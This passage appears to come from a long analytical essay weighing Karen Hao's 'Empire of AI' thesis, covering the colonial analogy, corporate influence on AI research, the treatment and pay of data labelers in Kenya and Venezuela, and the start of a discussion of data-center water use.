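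Hao isn't consistent about how literally she means the comparison. Her book presents it as a metaphor, but in an interview she said the companies "operate exactly like empires of old". *How AI Companies Became Empires*, which de Haro wrote after interviewing her, describes the parallel as a structural comparison.

Hao has always excluded violence from the comparison. In 2022 she wrote in MIT Technology Review that saying the AI industry was repeating colonial violence would diminish past traumas, and in the book she says the companies are not engaged in "the same overt violence and brutality". The 2022 article also excluded slavery and land, saying the industry did not seek to capture land as the conquistadors had. By 2025 she had added land to her list of what the companies seize, alongside energy and water. The spread of enormous data centers in the intervening years probably explains the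 change.

Hao told Hendrix that she had first applied the word "empire" to the whole industry, but that in the book each company is an empire of its own. She made the change because empires justified themselves by comparison with one another, as when the British claimed to be better than the Dutch. This puts competition at the center of the argument, but it makes the third feature, a monopoly on knowledge, hard to apply to a single company. OpenAI competes for researchers with Google, Meta, Anthropic and several firms founded by its former executives, so only the industry as a whole could have such a monopoly.

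### Where the idea came from

Couldry and Mejias (2019), the scholars who gave Hao the idea, wrote in *Making data colonialism liveable* that they used "colonialism" "not as a metaphor". They focused on its long-term function, which was to fuel industrial capitalism by taking resources and making the taking seem normal. In their view, data collection now does this to human life. Phones, online platforms and workplace monitoring turn what people do into raw material for profit. The only precedent they could find for such a large expansion of the resources available to business was the start of European colonialism around 1500.

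Couldry and Mejias (2022) argued that "capitalism" is not a good enough name for data colonialism, because capitalism itself grew out of the wealth that colonial powers had gathered, and an account that begins with capitalism leaves out its origins. In their theory, nearly everyone who uses a phone is subject to data colonialism, including an office worker in Boston, and poverty matters less to their argument than to Hao's.

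Her concern with poorer countries is closer to that of Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) in *Decolonial AI*. They drew on the sociologist Aníbal Quijano's concept of coloniality, which describes patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. A country can still have weak regulators and an economy that depends on richer states decades after independence. One of their examples was Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data-protection law was weaker there than in Britain.

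Mohamed and colleagues were more guarded than Hao would be. They called data labeling "a complicated scenario" because it offers income and flexible hours, but the pay is very low and workers have little protection. They also warned that dividing the world into a powerful center and an oppressed periphery can oversimplify people's lives.

Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) focuses on the physical side of AI, describing it as an extractive industry that needs minerals, energy and cheap labor as well as data. Crawford visited a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse, studied the police photographs that researchers had used to test face recognition, and organized the book by what the industry extracts. Much of this material reappears in *Empire of AI*, which Hao organized around one company and the people who run it.

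Hao had earlier applied these ideas to particular places in her 2022 series, reported with Heidi Swart, Andrea Paola Hernández and Nadine Freischlad (Pulitzer Center, 2022). In Johannesburg, Hao and Swart wrote about Vumacam, a company whose thousands of street cameras serve private security firms. Software flags movements it classes as unusual, and critics feared that in wealthy suburbs it would flag Black people on their way to work. Scholars there spoke of a digital apartheid. Hao told Hendrix that face-recognition companies had also come to South Africa to collect images of Black faces when the industry was facing criticism for making more errors on dark skin.

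In Venezuela, Hao and Hernández found data-labeling firms recruiting people made desperate by an economic collapse. In Indonesia, Hao and Freischlad followed ride-hailing drivers who met at roadside base camps and shared ways to get around the algorithm that assigned their trips, including unauthorized apps. The New Zealand article was about Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that built its own speech-recognition tool and kept control of the recordings.

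The colonial reading fits some of these cases much better than others. It works well in Johannesburg, where the cameras watch neighborhoods that apartheid law once reserved for white people, even though Vumacam is South African. It adds little in Jakarta, because Gojek is Indonesian and an Uber driver in Chicago would recognize most of its drivers' complaints. Foreign firms profited from distress in Venezuela, but that distress followed a fall in oil income and years of economic mismanagement, about two centuries after independence from Spain.

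### The East India Company

Hao compares the AI companies to the British East India Company. She told Hendrix that it began with trade that mostly benefited both sides, gained economic and then political leverage in India, and eventually could do as it liked without facing consequences. The British crown backed it throughout, and the state later took it over. Hao thinks Silicon Valley and the US government are now using each other in the same way.

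Her summary leaves out some steps in the company's history. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it traded from coastal posts, usually with the permission of local rulers, but it also built forts and hired soldiers. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, with help from Indian bankers and a general who had changed sides. In 1765, after another company victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which it could then use to buy Indian goods. William Dalrymple writes in *The Anarchy* (2019) that by 1803 its army had about 200,000 men, twice the size of Britain's own. The Crown took direct control in 1858, after a major rebellion. Hao spoke of "a couple hundred years" of company rule, but the company governed large territories for only about one century.

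The comparison shows that contracts don't rule out empire. In Bengal in 1700, merchants paid for their goods, and officials believed they could send the merchants away. In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help governments build data centers and to provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and public services. OpenAI also asks these governments to invest in Stargate. Hao worries that nobody can easily undo such arrangements once the data centers are built, and a government that ran its schools and ministries on one foreign company's model might indeed find it hard to refuse that company later.

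Still, the East India Company became a ruler through an army and then the power to tax, and OpenAI has neither. When Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI changed its privacy notices and gave users more control over their data so that it could return about a month later. In the review *Too early to tell*, Dessewffy praises the book's reporting but finds the East India parallel "sketchy" and asks whether Hao has identified a new kind of empire or given digital capitalism a more dramatic name.

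Hao accepts that speed is one important difference. She told The Intercept (2026) that the British Empire moved at the pace of ships, while AI companies move "at the pace of bits". If she is right, a dependence that took 150 years to develop in Bengal could now develop much faster. But AI products also go out of date quickly, and customers can change suppliers more easily than a province can expel an army.

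### Who controls knowledge about AI?

Figures on hiring and model building support Hao's third feature better than the comparison with Bengal does. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that about 21 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004 and nearly 70 percent in 2020. Over roughly the last decade of that period, industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 percent to almost all of them. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, attributed nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024 to companies, and its 2026 edition put the share for 2025 above 90 percent.

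Companies therefore have a near-monopoly on building advanced models, but they are far from having one on research. The 2025 edition of the same index found that universities were still the leading source of the most highly cited papers. Academics can test a commercial model from outside and publish its failures, but they usually can't examine its training data or repeat its training.

Other fields also lose out when so many engineers do the same thing. Seattle University's *Living Within the Empire of AI* reports Hao's complaint that AI firms are "extracting" engineering talent that might have gone into medicine, public health or alternative energy. The word is too strong for people who accept million-dollar salaries, but a public health laboratory may still suffer from their absence.

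Hao thinks money also influenced the direction of AI research. In her fourth chapter, which Neon Vagabond's *Empires of AI by Karen Hao thoughts* quotes at length, she retells the contest between symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules, and neural networks, which learn patterns from data. She argues that neural networks won partly because they suited wealthy funders, since they make money sooner and favor whoever has the most data. The blogger replies that symbolic AI lost because nobody knew how to write down most of what people know, and that anyone would prefer a method that gives useful results early.

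The order of events supports the blogger. Corporate money explains why neural networks grew so large better than it explains why researchers chose them. The result that convinced much of the field came from the University of Toronto in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, including OpenAI's future chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest with a neural network they had trained on two gaming chips. Google bought their small company the next year.

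Hao also makes a stronger accusation, telling The Intercept that companies actively censor "any research that reveals inconvenient truths". Her best evidence comes from Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team. In autumn 2020 they worked with the linguist Emily Bender and several others on the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The title refers to their description of a language model as a system that stitches words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

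"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gave several reasons to think that large language models could be too big. Training them uses a lot of energy, and the people who suffer most from climate change are among those least likely to benefit from the models. The training text is too large for anyone to check, and it overrepresents the views of people who dominate the internet. Competition over size draws researchers away from other approaches. Readers also naturally look for a mind behind fluent text, so they may trust statements that no one meant.

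Google's reviewers initially allowed the paper to be submitted to a conference. In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. On 2 December the company told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru has always said that Google fired her.

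Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that Gebru had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, though the company required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, responded that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had searched her work account for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google accused her of moving confidential documents out of its systems.

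Dean's complaint about the science had some merit. The paper repeated an estimate of the emissions from an automated search for a better model design, and Google researchers later calculated that the estimate was about 88 times too high for a company with equipment like theirs. But demanding that the authors withdraw the whole paper, rather than correct the error, was out of proportion. Later in December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and that a manager had told one group of authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

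If Google meant to suppress *Stochastic Parrots*, it failed. Hao obtained a draft and summarized it in MIT Technology Review within days of Gebru's departure. *Stochastic Parrots* came out in March 2021 and became one of the best-known papers on language models. Mohamed and Isaac were also working at DeepMind, which Google owned, when they published their paper on colonial patterns in AI earlier in 2020. Hao's "any research" is therefore much too broad. Company researchers can evidently publish some harsh criticism, but they can't rely on that freedom when the subject is a technology their employer plans to sell.

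There is less evidence of this kind about OpenAI. In December 2025 Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left the company after telling colleagues that its economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI defended the team's work. The agreements that threatened departing employees' equity are better evidence of control, though they restricted criticism of the company and did not stop staff from publishing research.

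Hao's comparison with oil companies also suggests looking for findings that AI companies withhold. Exxon's own scientists accurately predicted global warming from the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on it. A company that employs good scientists can still damage public knowledge by choosing which of their findings to release, and outsiders would have trouble detecting this from published papers alone.

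### Resources, labor and consent

The first feature, taking what belongs to others, fits data less well than it fits land. A farmer lost his field when a colonial company seized it, but a novelist still has her book after a company copies it, though she may lose income if people turn to the model instead. Creators can also go to court. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle, and colonial subjects seldom won anything comparable. Hao's point about reinterpreting the rules fits better, since the companies argued about the law only after they had copied the work.

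Data work has clearer colonial roots in some places than in others. Workers in Nairobi could sort English text for OpenAI because British rule had brought English to Kenya. But Dessewffy argues that global inequality predates the AI industry, and that data work gives a Venezuelan in a collapsing economy limited agency as well as new risks. The other half of the labor claim, about automation, fits the comparison with empire less well. Colonial powers usually wanted more workers and often forced people to work, whereas AGI would make many workers unnecessary. The Indian weavers who lost customers to machine-made British cloth are a closer precedent.

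OpenAI describes its work as a benefit to humanity, much as empires claimed a civilizing mission. Missionaries and development charities make similar claims, so the resemblance means little unless OpenAI's claim helped it take things it could not otherwise have taken.

The most common objection to the comparison is that AI companies don't force anyone to deal with them, since governments approve data centers and workers apply for jobs. Hao responded to a version of this in an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She said that poorer countries want a place in AI development but lack capital, so they can most easily offer their people, minerals and data. She sympathized with them because colonialism had deprived them of the economic growth that would have given them something else to offer.

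Philosophers such as Alan Wertheimer have argued that a bargain can leave both sides better off and still be exploitative, if one side uses the other's desperation to get unfair terms. But fairer terms would remedy such a bargain, whereas the remedy for conquest is for the conqueror to leave. When content moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union in 2023, they were seeking better conditions from the industry, and few of them wanted it to leave.

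The sovereignty of the countries where AI companies operate is harder for Hao to explain away. She told The Creative Process that empire and democracy are antithetical because empire ranks people while democracy treats them as equals. Yet Britain widened its electorate several times in the nineteenth century while its empire was growing. India was a colony because Indians had no vote on who governed them. Chileans can vote for their government, and residents of Cerrillos, near Santiago, delayed a Google data center for years and won a place in talks with their government.

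According to the idea of coloniality, AI companies profit from inequalities that colonial rule left behind, and they need no army to do so. This claim is more modest than calling each company an empire, and the evidence supports it better.

### What does the word explain?

A skeptic may accept all the reporting and still say that "empire" adds blame but no explanation. Deck found the thesis compelling but pointed out that OpenAI was hardly the first Silicon Valley company to resemble a colonial power and that Hao often leaves the argument in the background. Hao herself has compared the industry's political influence to that of the early railroad and oil companies, according to Seattle University. Those were large monopolistic businesses, and lawmakers dealt with them through regulation and antitrust law. If "empire" is to be more than a synonym for "large monopolistic firm", it should lead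 people to expect something that the other term does not.

If AI companies repeat colonial patterns, we should expect the costs to fall mainly on the poorer countries that Europe once ruled. Some data work fits this pattern, but data centers mostly don't, since the United States has far more of them than any other country. One of Hao's own examples in The Intercept is Memphis, Tennessee, where gas turbines that power a supercomputer owned by Elon Musk's company pollute a city with a history of environmental racism. Poor American neighborhoods could be called internal colonies, but if every case of the strong imposing costs on the weak counts as colonial, the word no longer helps predict where the harm will fall.

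The thesis also implies that AI companies and their home government will increasingly act as one. Some evidence supports this. Altman announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. That May, he was in the Gulf with President Trump, and the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, which is hard to explain if the industry controls the government. Trump later signed an executive order aimed at weakening state regulation, so the outcome is still open.

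The empire thesis is most useful for understanding competition. A textbook monopolist limits production and raises prices, and the usual remedy is more competition. AI companies have been building as fast as they can, often at a loss, and saying that they can't slow down because of their rivals. OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google, and several of its former leaders later started competitors. If Hao is right that each company is an empire in a race with the others, breaking OpenAI into three would increase the demand for chips, water and data. That counts against antitrust action, which de Haro includes among the possible remedies. But an economist could give the same warning without mentioning colonialism. British railway companies in the 1840s also overbuilt, partly because each feared that a rival would get the route first.

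## How were the people who label and filter the data treated?

Hao considers labor exploitation a feature of empires, and the example she and other critics cite most often is a few dozen workers in Nairobi. Starting in late 2021, these workers read descriptions of rape, murder and child abuse for OpenAI so that a program could learn to recognize such text. Their work made ChatGPT safer for its users.

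*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes gentler work on the same technology. The company hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork to write sample answers and rank the model's answers, four to nine at a time. Nineteen of them filled in an anonymous survey. On the whole they said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found the work repetitive. They may have been polite because OpenAI could hire them again, but their answers are still very different from what the workers in Nairobi told reporters.

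### The filter project in Kenya

GPT-3 was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks because of the internet text it had learned from. Cleaning that text by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades, according to *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation (Perrigo, 2023). OpenAI decided to train a separate program to clean it.

OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to the outsourcing firm Sama, beginning in November 2021. Much of the text seemed to come from the worst parts of the internet, and Hao later reported that OpenAI had prompted its own models to write some of it. A worker read each passage and marked what kind of sexual, violent or hateful content it contained. Engineers used the labeled passages to train a filter to detect similar content in new text. OpenAI built the filter into ChatGPT to catch such text before it reached a user.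 The labels also helped the company remove toxic passages from training data.

The labeling required judgment. One worker read a story in which a character is raped but later seems to take part willingly, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document with her question contains no answer.

A defender of OpenAI can point out that many users, some of them children, have never seen this material because a few people read it first. Hao adds a commercial motive, saying in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that OpenAI wanted the filter when it was trying to expand its business. Both can be true, and a critic can accept that the filter was worth building. Police forces also expose people to terrible things for the public's benefit, but they are still expected to pay those people properly and look after them.

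OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Perrigo reported that around three dozen workers worked in three teams covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Workers who later petitioned Kenya's parliament put the number at 51, according to a Guardian report quoted in *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and some passages ran to more than a thousand words. A worker who labeled 200 passages would have had less than three minutes for each. Sama said the target was 70 passages per shift.

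In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Within weeks, Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months earlier than agreed.

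Sama's managers gave employees another reason for ending the OpenAI project: TIME had just published an exposé of Sama's work for Facebook, in which moderators watched videos of executions and child abuse. Three days after the exposé, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the OpenAI work would end. The labelers' distress could also have been a reason, but it had evidently not been enough to stop the project sooner.

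### What the pay was worth

Perrigo saw workers' payslips as well as internal documents from both companies, so the figures are unusually good for this industry.

| Rate | US dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Junior labelers' take-home pay | 1.32 to 1.44 |
| Senior checkers' take-home pay | up to 2.00 |
| Sama's own range for the project, after tax | 1.46 to 3.74 |
| Minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi | 1.52 |
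| What OpenAI paid Sama | 12.50 |

A junior labeler therefore took home slightly less than the legal minimum for a receptionist, and about 11 percent of what OpenAI paid for the hour. Other accounts seem to contradict this. Daily Maverick (2025), summarizing Hao's book, put the workers' pay at barely more than the minimum wage. AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Sama has defended itself by saying it offered four times the local minimum.

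The accounts differ partly because Kenya sets separate minimum wages for different occupations, with higher rates for people hired by the hour than for those on a monthly salary. A junior labeler's basic salary was 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, and a bonus of about $70 for explicit content brought it to nearly 30,000. The monthly minimum for an unskilled laborer in Nairobi was then about 13,600 shillings, so the labelers earned roughly twice that. Sama's "four times" figure fits its Facebook moderators better, since some reported earning 60,000 shillings a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

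Average pay in formal jobs was around 70,000 shillings a month, more than twice what a labeler made, but only about one Kenyan worker in six had a formal job. By local standards, labeling paid poorly for skilled office work in English but fairly well for someone who would otherwise have sold vegetables or carried bricks.

Sama said the $12.50 hourly rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. Any outsourcing firm has such costs, so the gap between that rate and a junior labeler's take-home pay of $1.32 was not all profit. Still, a raise would have cost little. OpenAI said the contracts came to about $150,000 in the end, which buys 12,000 hours at $12.50. Doubling a junior labeler's take-home pay for all those hours would have cost about $16,000, plus tax, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI two years earlier.

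OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. It said it had understood that workers could get individual counseling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure to the material would be limited. This is a partial defense. OpenAI may well not have known what Sama's staff earned, and no document Perrigo described shows that it did. But the company chose the passages, and its researchers received questions from the people reading them, so it knew what the work involved. It could have written the protections it assumed into the contract and sent someone to check that workers received them.

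### What the work did to people

All four employees whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of bestiality he had read. They could see "wellness" counselors, but the sessions were rare because managers wanted more output. One worker said Sama had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama denied this, saying licensed therapists were available at any time.

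These witnesses were anonymous. Hao mainly added accounts of what happened to named people in the months afterward. She interviewed Mophat Okinyi, who had worked on the team reading sexual content and grew withdrawn at home. By Hao's account, he went out one evening to buy the fish his wife wanted for dinner and returned to find that she had packed her things and left with her daughter. His wife wrote to him that she no longer knew the man he had become.

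In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, Okinyi also described insomnia, depression and panic attacks. He said he was glad that ChatGPT had become popular, but "making it safe destroyed my family." His colleague Richard Mathenge thought the counselor was unqualified and recalled being asked basic questions, such as his name. OpenAI responded that it had hired Sama partly because of the firm's commitment to good practice.

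Testimony like this can establish that some people suffered badly, but not how many did or how much of a failed marriage was due to the job. Studies of content moderators, who review posts for social media companies, help answer these questions. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators for a 2023 paper and found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter of them. Moderators who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed, as one would expect if the material was the cause. Supportive colleagues seemed to reduce the effect, which suggests that employers can lessen the harm.

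A lawsuit against Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, alleges severe post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety in 140 former Sama moderators, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026). The figure can't be applied to OpenAI's project, because people who join a lawsuit over trauma are more likely than their colleagues to be ill, and these moderators watched videos, whereas OpenAI's team mostly read text.

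Sama invited Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, to inspect its East African operations in 2023. Fairwork (2025) reports that its initial evaluation gave the company no points. This was embarrassing for a firm that sold itself as "ethical AI", although a zero can also reflect poor documentation, because Fairwork awards points only where it finds clear evidence of fair conditions. Sama later supplied more evidence.

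### Venezuela and the labeling platforms

The workers in Nairobi had an office, a salary and a manager. Most data workers in Hao's other main example worked from home without a manager, through websites that paid per task, and competed for tasks with strangers in other countries.

Carmakers created much of the demand for data labeling. Self-driving cars are trained on video in which someone has outlined every vehicle, pedestrian and tree, and around 2017 the car industry began spending billions on this labeling. Venezuela's economy was collapsing at the same time, which Florian Alexander Schmidt, who studies the labeling industry, called "a freak coincidence". The country had well-educated people with internet access, and many homes had laptops that the government had given to schoolchildren. By mid-2018 about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and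 made up three-quarters of their workers, as Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández reported in MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022).

Scale AI followed in 2019 with its platform Remotasks. It advertised heavily on social media and then started an invitation-only program called Remotasks Plus, which promised training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. Workers soon complained that the program undercounted their hours. The company stopped paying for work beyond 60 hours a week, cut bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the program that April. Some workers said they never received their final pay, although Scale said its records showed nothing outstanding. Hao's book describes this pattern as deliberate, with Scale paying more than its competitors until those competitors moved on and then lowering its rates. The events fit that explanation, but they would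 also fit a start-up that had promised too much and then had more workers than it needed because of the pandemic.

Hernández opened a Remotasks account in Venezuela to test the workers' claims. She finished a tutorial and 20 tasks in two hours and earned 11 cents. A beginner's first two hours are not a fair measure of typical pay, and Scale gave the average for Venezuela as a little over 90 cents an hour. Forty hours a week at that rate would pay about $155 a month. Venezuela's legal minimum wage was then about $30 a month and has since fallen to $1.48, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Venezuela the hidden workforce behind oil AI and a fragile nation*. Nobody can live on that minimum, so earning more than it does not show that the work paid well.

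Hao's central figure is Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who trained as an oil engineer in Venezuela. She had a job offer from the industry, but by the time she graduated, inflation had made the salary too small to live on. She moved to Colombia in 2019, fell ill with diabetes and began labeling data full time for Appen, a platform whose clients included Google and Facebook. The work went well at first. She averaged $70 a week, about what a call center had paid her, and could rest when she needed to.

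Then more workers joined and tasks became scarcer. Appen's software distributed them based on signals such as location, speed and skill, and good tasks disappeared within seconds. Some weeks Fuentes earned $6 to $8, less than the $10 minimum for a withdrawal. Occasionally she made $300 in a few hours. After missing a $100 task because she was out for a walk, she walked only on weekends. She also installed a program that sounded an alarm when a task appeared, and left it on at night. When Appen suspended her account for "dishonest answers", she spent months getting the company to correct what it admitted was its own mistake.

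It is unclear how much of this belongs in a history of OpenAI. OpenAI was a client of Scale AI, but the Venezuelan workers mostly labeled images for cars and online shops, and Hao and Hernández did not report that these workers handled any of OpenAI's data. They argued that the whole AI industry learned from Venezuela how little it needed to pay. Scale's later recruiting in Kenya and North Africa supports this, but the evidence is about a market in which OpenAI was one of many buyers.

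### Were these jobs better than the alternatives?

Many economists would begin by noting that people chose this work. When Sama told the labelers that it was ending the OpenAI project to protect them, they replied that the work was how they provided for their families. Most then moved to other projects without the monthly bonus, and some lost their jobs. Fuentes told Hao, "I've survived because of this platform." Mike Volpi, an investor in Scale AI, said in 2019 that labeling data in an air-conditioned internet café was a better job than pulling a rickshaw.

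The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Sama lawsuit re poor working conditions human trafficking Kenya* quotes a more careful argument from Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, that paying far above local rates would "distort local labor markets". A very well-paid labeling job might tempt a nurse or teacher to leave work that the country needs more. That is a real risk with a large employer, but it's hard to see how high pay for three dozen people in a city of more than four million could have distorted the labor market.

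Some of this is supported by a randomized trial that David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and a colleague ran with young people in Nairobi who had applied to Sama. Those who were offered training and a chance at a job there later had higher earnings and less unemployment than those who were not. However, the trial concerned Sama's ordinary labeling work and measured economic outcomes, not effects such as trouble sleeping.

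Low-wage work doesn't always leave workers better off, even financially, so whether a bad job beats the alternative has to be measured case by case. Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon offered factory jobs to randomly chosen applicants in Ethiopia and reported in 2018 that the jobs hardly raised incomes. Most people soon quit, and serious health problems increased with each month of factory work.

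Critics of the industry mostly accept that the workers had nothing better, but object to how companies use their lack of options. Krystal Kauffman worked full time on Amazon's labeling marketplace, Mechanical Turk, because an illness kept her at home. People had told her for years that she was choosing low pay. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) answered that she "had no meaningful choice". A company that knows its workers can't leave has little reason to pay them more or answer their complaints.

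When annotators in North Africa protested against pay cuts of more than a third, Scale AI threatened to ban anyone who took part in "revolutions and protests", according to screenshots that Hao and Hernández obtained. Scale said it had brought the rates into line with similar projects. Workers in Kenya told CBS News that Scale's platform, Remotasks, sometimes closed their accounts the day before payday, citing a breach of its rules. In March 2024, as workers were starting to complain publicly, Remotasks abruptly shut down in Kenya and locked everyone out. The company later said it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines.

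Julian Posada, who studies data workers in Latin America, said any local remedy is difficult because "platforms can move." If Kenya alone required higher pay, some of the work would go to a poorer country. That is a reason for common standards across countries, or for pressure on the few large companies that buy most of the labels. It also partly vindicates Janah, since a single contractor that doubled its wages might lose its clients.

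Hao's comparison with indentured servitude is too strong. An indentured laborer was bound for several years and could go to prison for leaving, whereas Fuentes could have quit at any time. Her complaint was that Appen had too few obligations to her, and she wanted an ordinary job there, with regular hours, a manager and health insurance.

### Courts and unions in Kenya

Kenyan courts have been hearing cases about the treatment of Sama's workers for more than four years, though OpenAI is not a defendant in the main ones. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and more than 180 others followed in 2023. They allege forced labor, human trafficking, unlawful dismissal and damage to their mental health, and seek $1.6 billion. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it was not based there. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in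 September 2024. The ruling matters to any foreign company that hires Kenyans through a contractor, including OpenAI.

In April 2026 a judge ordered a Meta executive and several of Sama's witnesses to appear for cross-examination, but the court had not yet set a date for the full hearing (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). Thirty more former moderators have since sued for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

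If the workers suing Sama win, the company may no longer exist to pay them. Meta ended a major contract with Sama that April, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs. By November it was winding down and selling its assets. It blamed the lawsuits in a letter to creditors that Perrigo (2026) obtained for *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group, responded by calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the group's complaint that the present system leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the company that benefits from their work stays beyond their reach.

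Someone who agrees with Janah could say that Kenya lost a thousand jobs because of the litigation. Kenya's government has been open to that view. According to 35 tech workers, the president said in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. The workers went to court to stop the resulting bill, as described in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*.

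Mathenge, Okinyi and others who had worked on OpenAI's filter petitioned parliament in 2023 to investigate their treatment. That May, Mathenge was among about 150 workers who voted to form a union for moderators, according to TIME's profile of him. The union grew to more than 400 members while Okinyi was chairman, according to *Mophat Okinyi*. A separate group in Nairobi, the Data Labelers Association, had about 800 members by October 2025 and was drafting a code of conduct for the platforms. Kenya still had no law on data labeling then, according to *New Report by AFP* (2025).

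### The shift toward expert data work

The market for this labor has changed a good deal since Okinyi's team finished its work. Language models can now do much of the simple sorting, and in August 2023 OpenAI proposed using GPT-4 to label harmful content so that fewer people would have to look at it. That would reduce both the trauma and the number of jobs. Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk, which once had more than 500,000 registered workers, on 30 September 2026.

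Meanwhile, AI companies have begun paying for knowledge their models lack. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. That is over a hundred times what a junior labeler in Nairobi took home. Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and engineers for AI companies, said its contractors earned an average of more than $85 an hour that year.

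The many people who check chatbots' answers earn more than annotators in Nairobi or Bogotá and far less than engineers in California, according to a Guardian investigation quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Even with this better pay, workers have sued both Surge AI and Scale AI in California, saying the companies wrongly classed them as independent contractors. The workers suing Surge also say they were not paid for training, according to Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued*.

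The older kind of work continues. In 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan, says he spent eight hours a day labeling pornography frame by frame for an AI data company, then worked a second job sending sexual messages to lonely people while posing as a chatbot's various characters.

OpenAI's role in this is hard to establish. In June 2025 it was phasing out its work with Scale AI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Meta was investing $14.3 billion in Scale at the time, and Scale's other clients feared that Meta would learn what they were building. Perrigo noted in 2023 that OpenAI did not disclose the names of its outsourcing partners. Since then, most public information about them has come from leaks and business news, which give much more attention to bankers paid $150 an hour than to workers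 paid a dollar or two.

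## How much water and power do the data centers take, and who bears the cost?

In *Empire of AI*, Hao treats seizing other people's resources as a mark of empire, and her main examples are water, electricity and land. This argument depends more on arithmetic than her reporting on labor does. Her most quoted number, about a proposed data center in Chile, was wrong by a factor of 1,000, which weakens some of her conclusions much more than others.

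### Why a data center needs water

In the older, cheaper way of cooling chips, water absorbs their heat and flows to a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates. Evaporating a liter of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A site that draws 100 megawatts and sheds all its heat this way would evaporate about 3.6 million liters a day. Operators also have to drain and replace some of the remaining water so that minerals don't build up.

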